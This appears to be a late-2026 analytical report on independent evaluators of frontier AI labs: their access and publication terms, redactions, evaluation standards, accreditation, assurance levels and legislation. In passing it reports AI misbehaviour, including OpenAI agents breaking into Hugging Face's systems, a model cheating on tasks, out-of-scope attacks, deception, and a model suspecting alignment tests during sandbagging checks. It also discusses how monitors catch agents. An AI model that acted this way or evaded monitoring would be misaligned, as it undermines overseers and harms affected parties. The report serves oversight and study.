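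The report opens with a statement that the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. This is more helpful than no statement, but what counted as "important" was a subjective judgement. METR discloses that the companies removed a number of interesting supporting details and that it did not mark those removals.

Any company could also withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its non-public information. If a fifth company had taken part and left after seeing an unfavourable private report, readers would not have known. The four published cases could then look better than the industry as a whole.

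METR is unusually frank about how its need for good relations with the companies affected the work. It designed the silent exit partly for this reason, and it did not contest every redaction. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't solidly defend and that wasn't especially relevant to the main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Leaving out a claim it can't defend is ordinary good practice, but the lack of comparisons is a greater loss, because a customer or regulator might reasonably want to know which of the four companies monitors its agents best.

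METR stands by its conclusions and has tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. It thinks future assessments need clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

### Investigating the attack on Hugging Face

METR had to work much faster after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. Three outsiders examined OpenAI's records, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. According to Reuters, they noticed gaps in the data and told OpenAI, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of their three visits, which took six days rather than the planned two.

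The length of a visit matters because investigators often discover what is missing only after they start reading. If OpenAI had held these investigators to the original two days, they would have had to write their report from the incomplete records and might not have noticed that anything was missing.

They left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledge in their report have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers" (quoted in Mother Jones). One can check what agents report against the passages they cite, but it is harder to know what they overlooked.

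Investigators can estimate how often agents wrongly dismiss records by checking a random sample of the dismissed ones. Suppose agents sort 50,000 records and mark 40,000 as irrelevant. If investigators read 300 of those at random and find nothing important, they can be about 95% confident that the agents wrongly dismissed fewer than 1% of the 40,000. But 1% is 400 records, and one of them might contain the explanation for the whole incident. An investigation that relies on agents should therefore report how many of the dismissed records people checked and what they found.

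OpenAI redacted non-public information from METR and Redwood's report. METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and they praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. They also admitted they worried that a harsh report might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident, and that this worry had influenced their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction.

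Changes of emphasis and tone are hard for outsiders to judge. An evaluator may reasonably correct an exaggerated sentence, but may also move an alarming fact from the first page to the tenth without removing any information. METR handled this problem better in its review of Anthropic's February report, where readers can compare the text before and after the expected changes.

### The negotiations over publication

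Anthropic and OpenAI both publicly endorsed evaluators' freedom to publish in September 2026, but two people familiar with their private talks told Reuters that both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. One of the sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

The companies feared that findings might reveal trade secrets and that evaluators might take what they learned to a rival. One source said the parties had discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

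A rule against working at two companies would be reasonable for individuals but would do a lot of damage if applied to whole organisations. METR could produce its *Frontier Risk Report* only because four companies gave it access at the same time, and there are too few competent evaluators for each company to have its own.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. It reserves the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while those evaluators get to know its models and establish a working relationship. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and evaluators may disclose that it made major redactions.

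These replies are consistent with companies having considerable control over what evaluators publish. Reuters saw a contract between a developer and an evaluator that could bar the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is confidential at first, so such a term can let the developer decide whether most of the evidence is published. Another person with experience of such dealings told Reuters that the facts a company considers its most valuable secrets are sometimes the ones a reader needs to judge a model's risk.

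The case for Anthropic's exception for new evaluators is also weaker than it sounds. A new evaluator may well misunderstand an internal system, but Anthropic could help prevent errors with only the right to comment. The right to approve also lets Anthropic block a correct report, and a new evaluator has less public standing than METR to object.

The one-page White House accord did not settle any of this because it did not specify how companies should conduct independent reviews. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day.

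### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish some safety information because it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can read this information and give the public their evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison is generous, because bank inspectors have legal powers and a bank can't end their inspection, while Anthropic invited METR and can presumably withdraw the invitation.

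Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. In the first, they investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may challenge publicly. In the third, they have nearly the same access as an employee and publication rights similar to those in the second.

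| | METR | SecureBio | Accenture (through Faculty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier | Third | First | Not stated |
| Duration | Not reported | Not reported | Investment planned over five years; length of each evaluation not reported |
| Access | Six people with company laptops, office space and roughly the same systems as Anthropic's risk staff | Review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons | In September, Anthropic promised access "comparable to an employee's"; details still open |
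| Exclusions | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Not reported | Not reported |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks | Not reported | Planned; terms not reported |
| Payment | None, under METR's general policy | Not reported | Anthropic pays directly |
| Publication | No approval needed; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly | Anthropic must approve | Not reported |

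Accenture's place in Anthropic's tiers of evaluators is uncertain. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reported Anthropic's statement in September that embedded specialists would be able to observe models during training, speak to employees and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. But in October, METR was the only evaluator in the top tier. Reuters reported that Anthropic's other partnerships were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Accenture was therefore either in a lower tier or not yet in one. Anthropic may also have the right to approve Accenture's reports if it treats Accenture as a new evaluator.

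METR's terms largely fulfil Amodei's promise. CNA reports that METR can publish its assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. SecureBio's terms do not fulfil the promise, because Anthropic can refuse publication altogether. Anthropic has said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the current review. Readers should therefore check which terms applied before giving two reports from inside Anthropic the same weight.

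Even METR's access has an important gap, because it excludes customer data. This protects people who never agreed to an inspection, but it also hinders comparisons like OpenAI's study of Codex. Details of a model's architecture may also matter, for example if a new design makes the model's reasoning harder for people to read. METR has said its report will describe such limits openly.

### OpenAI's four agreements

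OpenAI gave each of its four evaluators a separate task. Much of the work concerns alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Analyse models' internals to monitor and debug training |
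| Duration | Four months, six people | Not reported | Six weeks from early December; about eight more planned for early 2027 | Not reported |
| Access | Selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, raw reasoning text, selected tests, many transcripts | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
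| Exclusions | Whatever OpenAI withholds for security, trade secrets or technical infeasibility | Other training runs, in the first phase | Whatever OpenAI declines to provide | Not reported |
| Staff to interview | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can ask for others | Not reported | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Not reported |
| Payment | Not reported | None, under METR's general policy | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Not reported |
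| Publication | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information | Not reported | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models | Goodfire will publish some of what it learns |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. METR can set its own priorities within the selected run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. According to thezvi, METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents and gave the attack on Hugging Face as an example. OpenAI and METR have tentatively agreed on a second, broader assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring, but they have not yet settled its scope.

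Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms especially clearly. Each member of Transluce's team needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security risks, confidentiality risks and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the work and will report what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also go directly to the committee.

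The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction. Transluce will test at least one such model but can report publicly only on released ones. If an unreleased model deceives its testers more often than its predecessors, the public may not hear of it from Transluce when the information would be most useful. The committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings. It is independent of OpenAI's management but belongs to the foundation that oversees the company, so reporting to it can't replace reporting to the public.

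Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and is the least like an audit. thezvi thinks it looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work is useful safety research, but it isn't a fourth independent opinion on whether OpenAI's models are safe.

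OpenAI's published protocols also cover disclosure of conflicts, cooling-off periods and the timing of publication. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase.

### Whether OpenAI's terms meet Altman's pledge

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Many AI safety researchers told NPR that the November terms fall far short of this, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said the evaluators have very narrow tasks and only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's Slack, the messaging service its staff use every day. thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

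OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the evaluators get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use. In its announcement, OpenAI cited its commitments under the White House accord, which requires much less than Altman promised.

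The critics are right about the wording of the pledge. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Anthropic's agreement with METR a month earlier suggests that OpenAI could have offered access closer to an employee's. Terms differ between evaluators because there is no standard, but that does not change what "employee-like" means.

The agreements could still produce valuable evidence. Apollo will examine training, safety tests and internal use of the same company's models, which few outsiders have been able to do. Nathan Calvin called METR's task extremely narrow, but he considers the four projects a reasonable first step. Their main weakness is that evaluators with a fixed task are less likely to find unexpected problems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's hope that evaluators will "uncover failures we may not have anticipated".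 Evaluators have fewer chances to do so if they can read only selected records and speak mainly to selected people.

Mother Jones objects that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much of what the evaluators can examine. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. The criticism is fair, although any company will insist on some security checks. A better arrangement would let OpenAI object to a person or a request if it gave a reason, and let someone outside the company decide whether the reason is good enough.

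### Talking to employees

Von Arx argues that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. A document may show that a safety test took place, but an employee may know that the team rushed it or ignored a strange result.

Apollo's agreement restricts its conversations with OpenAI employees in two ways. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Apollo also can't publish information from a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

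OpenAI has a legitimate reason to want Apollo to confirm employees' claims with the company, because an employee may misremember something or know only part of the story. But asking OpenAI for confirmation can expose the source. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team skipped a test, and Apollo finds no record of this and asks OpenAI. If only four people worked on that test, OpenAI can easily guess who talked. Employees can foresee this and may stay silent.

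Around the beginning of October, shortly before its November agreements, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR for the Hugging Face investigation. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

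Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked trade secrets, which he denies. Wang said that OpenAI's message to its staff was that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups.

OpenAI says that the three safety researchers it fired violated clear policies on sensitive information, and denies that it fired anyone for raising safety concerns. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three asked the company to keep working with outside researchers, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion between its safety staff and outsiders. OpenAI said that it agreed with these recommendations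 and remained committed to outside evaluators, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI has not published details of the alleged violations, and may have good legal reasons not to. The researchers' statements are specific, but they describe what OpenAI told them, and it may have had other reasons that it did not share. Both accounts could be partly true if the researchers' jobs required frequent contact with METR and the rules about what they could share were unclear.

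Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. So far, OpenAI has not broken off the relationship. On 22 October, METR published the results of three weeks of tests that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood had run on OpenAI's internal monitoring. In November, OpenAI chose METR as one of its four evaluators. The narrow scope of that agreement gives the fear some support, but OpenAI may have had other reasons for limiting the scope.

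The dismissals can discourage employees from talking even if OpenAI's account is correct, because other employees don't know which conversations weren't allowed. OpenAI could reduce this effect by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell an embedded evaluator and promising not to punish anyone who follows them. Private interviews, which METR proposed in October, would also help if the company doesn't learn who said what.

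### How a redaction can hide what a conclusion rests on

Some redactions are necessary, because a report that explains exactly how to avoid a company's monitoring could help an attacker, or a later model that reads it in training. But a justified redaction can make a conclusion just as hard to check as an unjustified one.

Suppose an evaluator tests a company's monitor, a program that looks for misbehaviour by AI agents. The evaluator stages 200 attempts at misbehaviour, of which 180 are routine and 20 could cause serious harm. The monitor catches 188. The company redacts the breakdown by type because it would show attackers where the monitor is weakest. The public report states that the monitor caught 94% of attempts and that the evaluator considers it adequate.

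Two very different sets of results would fit this text:

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Routine attempts caught | 169 of 180 (94%) | 178 of 180 (99%) |
| Serious attempts caught | 19 of 20 (95%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| All attempts caught | 188 of 200 (94%) | 188 of 200 (94%) |

Most readers would probably agree that the monitor is adequate in case A, but many would disagree in case B, because it misses half of the attempts that matter most. The evaluator may have a good reason for its conclusion in either case, such as a second safeguard that stops the serious attempts. But readers can't tell which case they are looking at, even if the report marks where text was removed.

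Most usefully, the evaluator could add whether the missing evidence strengthens or weakens its conclusion. In case B it could write, "The full results support our conclusion less strongly than the overall figure suggests." An attacker would learn that the monitor has some weakness but not where it is. In the notice, the evaluator should also describe the type of information removed, here a breakdown of results by type of attempt, and state who asked for the removal, why, and whether the evaluator agreed.

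Several of the agreements let evaluators comment on redactions or other restrictions. METR can publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions. Apollo can explain how OpenAI's redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce can say whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. These rights help readers only if evaluators use them, so a short notice with every redaction would be better than one that appears only when the evaluator considers the omission important. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR gave notice only of omissions it considered important, so readers couldn't tell how many details were missing.

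A second reader could also check the full version. Transluce plans to send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which would partly do this, but an outside evaluator with no stake in the first report would be more convincing. The first evaluator could also publish a hash of the unredacted report on the day the public version appears. If the company later released the full text, anyone could check it against the hash to confirm that nobody had changed it.

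Many redactions can also be temporary. Once the company has fixed the monitor and tested the repair, the breakdown is much less useful to an attacker but still helps readers judge whether the original conclusion was sound. The agreement could set a date for reviewing each redaction and require the company to give a new reason for any it wants to keep.

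## Standards and laws for judging an evaluation

An evaluator can run a poor test despite having generous access and full freedom to publish, or a careful one despite having a stake in the result. Separate standards cover tests, the organisations that run them and audits of a whole company, and most are voluntary.

### Guidance on running a test

The most detailed international guidance on tests is *Best Practice*, which the ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued in July 2026 for third-party evaluators. It builds on NIST AI 800-2, a document on automated tests from the US standards agency. The network links to the initial draft of that document, which NIST released for public comment. Both documents are voluntary.

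The network advises evaluators to first write down why they are running the test, exactly which ability they want to measure, and why the chosen tasks are good evidence of that ability. It also considers pre-registration best practice and wants evaluators to agree even on a draft of the report before they set up the model.

The network's most specific rule concerns tuning. Evaluators often try many prompts and settings to get the best out of a model, a process called elicitation. If they then report the highest score, that score is partly due to luck. Suppose a model's true success rate is 50% with each of twenty prompts, and chance shifts each score independently by about 5 points. The highest score will be about 59% on average, but the model would score about 50% with that prompt on new questions.

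The network therefore asks evaluators to divide the questions into three separate sets:

- Two to five questions for trying things out.
- 70–80% of the questions for tuning the prompts and settings.
- 20–30% for the final score. Evaluators should not look at these during tuning.

Such a split makes the final score imprecise on a small benchmark. Tier 4 of FrontierMath now has 43 problems, so about 9 to 13 would be left for the final score. With 11 problems and a success rate of 50%, the standard error is about 15 percentage points. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with few questions might do better to tune on a different benchmark with similar questions.

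OpenAI's May 2026 playbook starts with the claim a test is meant to support, because different claims need different harnesses. It says that evaluators should use the strongest credible harness and budget to show what a model can do. To show that one model is better than another, they should give both the same tasks, scoring and budget, and choose the harness or harnesses in advance. To show that safeguards work, they should attack the safeguards as hard as the expected attacker could.

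In one example from the playbook, AISI raised the token budget in a simulated cyberattack from 10 million to 100 million, and performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the higher limit. OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe such a score as the performance at that budget, not as the most the model can do. It also suggests reporting the expected cost of a success. If an attack works in 2% of attempts and each attempt costs $50, a success costs $2,500 on average, which many criminals could afford.

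OpenAI also wants reports to explain how evaluators checked for cheating, refusals, contamination, faulty tasks and sandbagging (doing badly on purpose). These checks can change a result a lot. METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 when METR stopped counting successes that came from cheating. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by making it aware that high scores might lead its developer to remove knowledge from it or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none of the control samples.

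The two documents differ in what they cover and how much they ask for:

| | International network | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Automated tests that use existing questions | Agents that work through many steps, and safeguards |
| Harness | Shared software such as Inspect or Moonshot | Depends on the claim; for capability tests of OpenAI's models, at least one baseline in its own harness, Codex |
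| Repeated runs | Several per question, with the number recorded | State the number of attempts and, where relevant, the cost per success |
| Tuning | Separate questions for tuning and for the final score | No such rule |
| Settings | Model version, provider, sampling, reasoning effort, safeguards, exact version of the code | Model, reasoning effort, tools, harness, safeguards, budget |
| Transcripts | Keep full logs of the model and of any model used as a grader | Review samples in every assessment |
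| Statistical uncertainty | Report standard errors or intervals | Not on its list of what to report |

The network is stronger on statistics and OpenAI is stronger on agents, which matter more for most current safety questions. OpenAI's request that evaluators use Codex deserves some caution, because a harness built for OpenAI's own models could give them an advantage in a ranking. In a test of dangerous abilities, however, a higher score is bad for OpenAI, so the request works against its interest.

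The network suggests that evaluators compare their early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences. This is a good way to find bugs, but it could also introduce a bias. An evaluator who looks for bugs only when the two scores disagree will tend to confirm the developer's figure, so evaluators should search just as hard when the scores match.

Evaluators could follow both documents and still publish too little for another team to repeat the work. The network asks them to keep full logs but does not ask them to publish the logs, and OpenAI makes an exception for security and confidentiality.

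Neither document covers tests of how a model tends to behave, such as whether it deceives people or attacks targets outside its task. The network excludes these tests, and OpenAI says it isn't trying to settle how outsiders should conduct them. AISI's findings on Astra's out-of-scope attacks come from this type of test, as do Apollo's findings on deception. Some of the most worrying results about frontier models therefore come from tests with the least agreement on method.

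### Who counts as a qualified and independent evaluator

The EU has gone furthest in defining who may evaluate a model. Its AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Developers can sign a Code of Practice that explains how to comply, or show by other means that they meet the law.

Developers that sign the Code must test such a model themselves and also have outsiders evaluate it. They don't need outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or if they search early and can't find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

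interface, a European think tank, argued that developers should have to search for four weeks before getting an exemption. The final Code comes close to this, since it gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of a proper search. Both exceptions still leave a lot to the developer, which makes the first judgement about whether two models are similar and whether the evaluators who answered its call are good enough.

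To qualify under the Code, evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, technical skill and experience in testing models, and adequate information security. They must also agree to protect commercial secrets. The security requirement is sensible even for the best-known evaluators. METR's *Updates* discloses that attackers stole one of its API keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers accessed no sensitive information in either incident.

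The Code also gives evaluators a role after a model's release, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Developers must give enough independent evaluators free access to their most advanced model versions, including some with minimal safeguards, unless an equally safe model is already available. They must also publish how they select these evaluators and get permission before training on the evaluators' questions or the model's answers.

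Developers must also not retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who test in good faith. In return, evaluators must not disrupt the service, mishandle sensitive data, endanger the public or use their findings to pressure the developer. They must follow a disclosure policy, which should allow publication within 30 business days unless the findings pose a high systemic risk. These terms are better than those in several of the private agreements between developers and evaluators. But a developer that dislikes a report could still choose someone else to test its next model before release.

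The Code does not specify how to measure independence, and the European Commission's AI Office is developing a scoring system for evaluators. It presented a proposal at a July 2026 workshop with experts from 19 organisations and published a report on the workshop that October. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says that evaluators should be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Workshop participants generally liked the proposal but raised questions and concerns, and suggested criteria for scoring financial and management independence. The report gives the AI Office's current views, which may change.

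A score from a regulator would improve on AEF-1, which relies on evaluators to disclose their own conflicts of interest. But a single total could hide a serious weakness. An evaluator that scored 10 out of 10 for skill and 2 for independence would have the same total as one that scored 6 for each. The AI Office could avoid this by setting a minimum for each criterion and publishing the separate scores.

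### What accreditation and proficiency tests could add

Other fields check laboratories before relying on their results. A laboratory that measures lead in drinking water can apply for accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. Assessors from an accreditation body examine the laboratory's staff, equipment, methods and records, and watch some of the work. They return periodically and can recommend that the body withdraw the accreditation. The accreditation covers only named tests, so a laboratory accredited for measuring lead in water has not shown that it can find pesticides in food.

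Laboratories also take proficiency tests. An organiser sends the same material to many laboratories without telling them the correct value, then converts each laboratory's answer into a z-score:

z = (laboratory's result − assigned value) ÷ standard deviation

The assigned value is the organiser's best estimate of the right answer, and the standard deviation reflects how much variation the organiser considers acceptable. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and a score below −3 or above 3 is unsatisfactory. A score between 2 and 3, or between −3 and −2, is a warning.

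The first joint exercise of the AI safety institutes, in 2024, resembled a proficiency test. Suppose an organiser had set an invented assigned value of 95.5% for Llama-3.1 on the school maths problems, with an equally invented standard deviation of 1.5 points. Singapore's first result, 89.9%, would have had a z-score of −3.7, and its corrected result, 96.2%, about 0.5. The test would have revealed a software fault that an assessor could easily have missed while reading the team's procedures.

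That exercise used a simple ability that anyone could measure on a public model. A proficiency test for safety evaluators would need harder material with a known answer. Just as organisers of water tests can add a measured amount of lead, an AI organiser could train several downloadable models to hide a harmless skill, leave others unchanged, and ask evaluators which is which. The results would show how often an evaluator finds a hidden ability and how often it raises a false alarm.

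Measuring an evaluator's detection rate well would take many models. If an evaluator finds the hidden skill in 9 models out of 10, the 95% interval for its true detection rate still runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. The organiser would also need to know the answers from how it built the models, because the average of three or four evaluators is a poor guide to the truth. Success on downloadable models would be weaker evidence about a more capable closed model, which might hide an ability better.

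Accreditation would have to be specific to a type of risk and a method, since an evaluator who is skilled at running biology tests may not be skilled at interpreting a model's activations. It should also expire sooner than in most fields because evaluation methods become outdated quickly.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends an accreditation programme with several grades and specialty endorsements, and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the American body that oversees auditors of public companies. The new body would have government-approved standards and the power to revoke accreditation. Similarly, interface wants the EU's AI Office to establish a clear accreditation scheme.

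Accreditation could also protect established evaluators from competition if they write the requirements and new organisations can't afford to meet them. Proficiency tests partly address this, because a small newcomer can show its skill by finding what the organiser hid.

### Four levels of assurance

An accredited, independent evaluator may still have done only a short, narrow evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an audit can support. An AAL describes the strength of the whole audit, while Charnock and colleagues' access levels describe only what an evaluator could see and for how long.

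| Level | What the auditor does | Evidence | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Reviews particular systems for a limited time | Relies heavily on information from the company | The most that current practice achieved; recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Assesses risks across the company | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
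| AAL-3 | Covers the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Takes still fewer of the company's claims for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Checks continuously, in a way designed to withstand deception | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The evidence may include a model's internals, records of its training, the company's use of its computers, governance records and interviews with staff. Auditors need more of this evidence at higher levels. The paper recommends that conclusions at any level state the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions change. For example, a finding that a monitor catches most misbehaviour might lapse when the company replaces the monitor or gives its agents new tools.

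Some work since January has gone beyond AAL-1 in some ways. METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR had access to data on training and computing, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. This is similar to the evidence for an AAL-2 audit, but METR used it to answer one question, while an AAL-2 audit has to look at risks across the company.

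One objection to the higher levels is their cost. Auditors would need months rather than days, and the company's staff would have to answer their questions and prepare secure access. The largest developers can probably afford AAL-2, but a smaller company with a less capable model might struggle. The paper partly addresses this by recommending AAL-2 only for the companies closest to the state of the art.

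AAL-4 also has a deeper problem, because auditors would have to show that a company has no secret models. The company could train one on undeclared computers or on computers rented through another firm. Secure hardware can prove that one chip ran a particular program, but it can't rule out that another chip ran something else. To do that, auditors would need to account for nearly all of the company's computing power, and continuous access on that scale would also give thieves and rivals a new target.

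The paper acknowledges that AAL-3 and AAL-4 need further research, and it recommends pilots. Several of its authors work for organisations that would do the audits, including METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AVERI, so they stand to benefit from demand for more thorough audits. That doesn't make the levels less useful as labels. A bigger danger is that a company will advertise "AAL-1" as if it were a safety rating. An AAL describes how thorough the audit was, so a company could undergo an AAL-2 audit and fail it badly.

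### Which rules have legal force

The EU's rules can already lead to fines, the White House accord is voluntary, and the American FRONTIER Act is only a proposal.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | White House accord | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers that signed | Frontier developers, with duties that depend on their size |
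| Who chooses the auditor | The developer, under the Code's rules on qualifications and independence | Not specified | The government would license competing verifiers |
| What is published | Summaries of safety frameworks and model reports, where needed to reduce risk | Not specified | Information about models, and reports on safety incidents |
| Dates | Duties began in August 2025 and enforcement in August 2026; models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 | Signed in September 2026 | Introduced on 23 July 2026; still in committee that September |
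| Penalties | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None | Verifiers could lose their licences |

The fines enforce the AI Act, not the Code, so a developer that has not signed the Code can try to satisfy the Act without outside evaluators, but it would have to persuade the AI Office that its own methods are adequate.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would give outside auditors a more important role. Its requirements include model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). An independent organisation would have to decide whether a company's safety protocols are rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). OpenAI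 supports this requirement but has not endorsed the whole bill.

A verifier under the FRONTIER Act would have to judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough, with no generally accepted criteria to guide it. This is much more demanding for an auditor than testing a model. METR could report that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached the Critical threshold without saying whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

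Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this kind of independent verification, likes that the bill sets a goal without fixing the test methods. Licensed verifiers could improve their methods as they compete, and the government could revoke the licence of any verifier whose work proved inadequate. Fathom also wants the government to be able to push companies to fix gaps early, not only when a catastrophe is imminent.

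Competition could also weaken the verifiers if developers choose and pay their own, as the plants in Gujarat did. The government would then need back-checks as well as the power to revoke licences, because that power alone doesn't make anyone more likely to expose a false report.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, hoped in September for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Democrats then won the House in the midterm elections and will take over the Energy and Commerce Committee, which is responsible for the bill, in January 2027 (Keith (2026), in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*). Any bill that Congress has not passed by then lapses, and a member has to reintroduce it. The FRONTIER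 Act has a Democratic co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, who could do so.

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expect that the states may act faster than Congress. But the states' role is in dispute. The draft from which the FRONTIER Act came would, for three years, override state laws on how developers build models. According to Trahan's office, the frontier safety laws of Illinois (SB 315), California and New York would come under federal control.

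California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers that volunteer. Certified developers would get a defence against some lawsuits over injuries or property damage, which gives them a reason to volunteer, whereas the EU relies on the threat of fines. But if a body certified a developer carelessly, the defence could protect that developer from lawsuits by people its model had harmed.

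AB 1405 would make auditors register with the state before they carry out AI audits required by state law, and would let people report misconduct by auditors. It would not make any developer hire an auditor, so its effect depends on other laws that do. A public register would still help readers find out whether anyone has complained about an auditor.

### Judging METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5

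Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, and METR (2026) published a summary of its evaluation of the model the same day. METR tried to assess whether using the model would now dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model.

| Criterion | What METR disclosed | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | It used five tasks, including a low-budget version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly, and a dataset of rated arguments | Partly repeatable: outsiders can run similar tasks on the public model |
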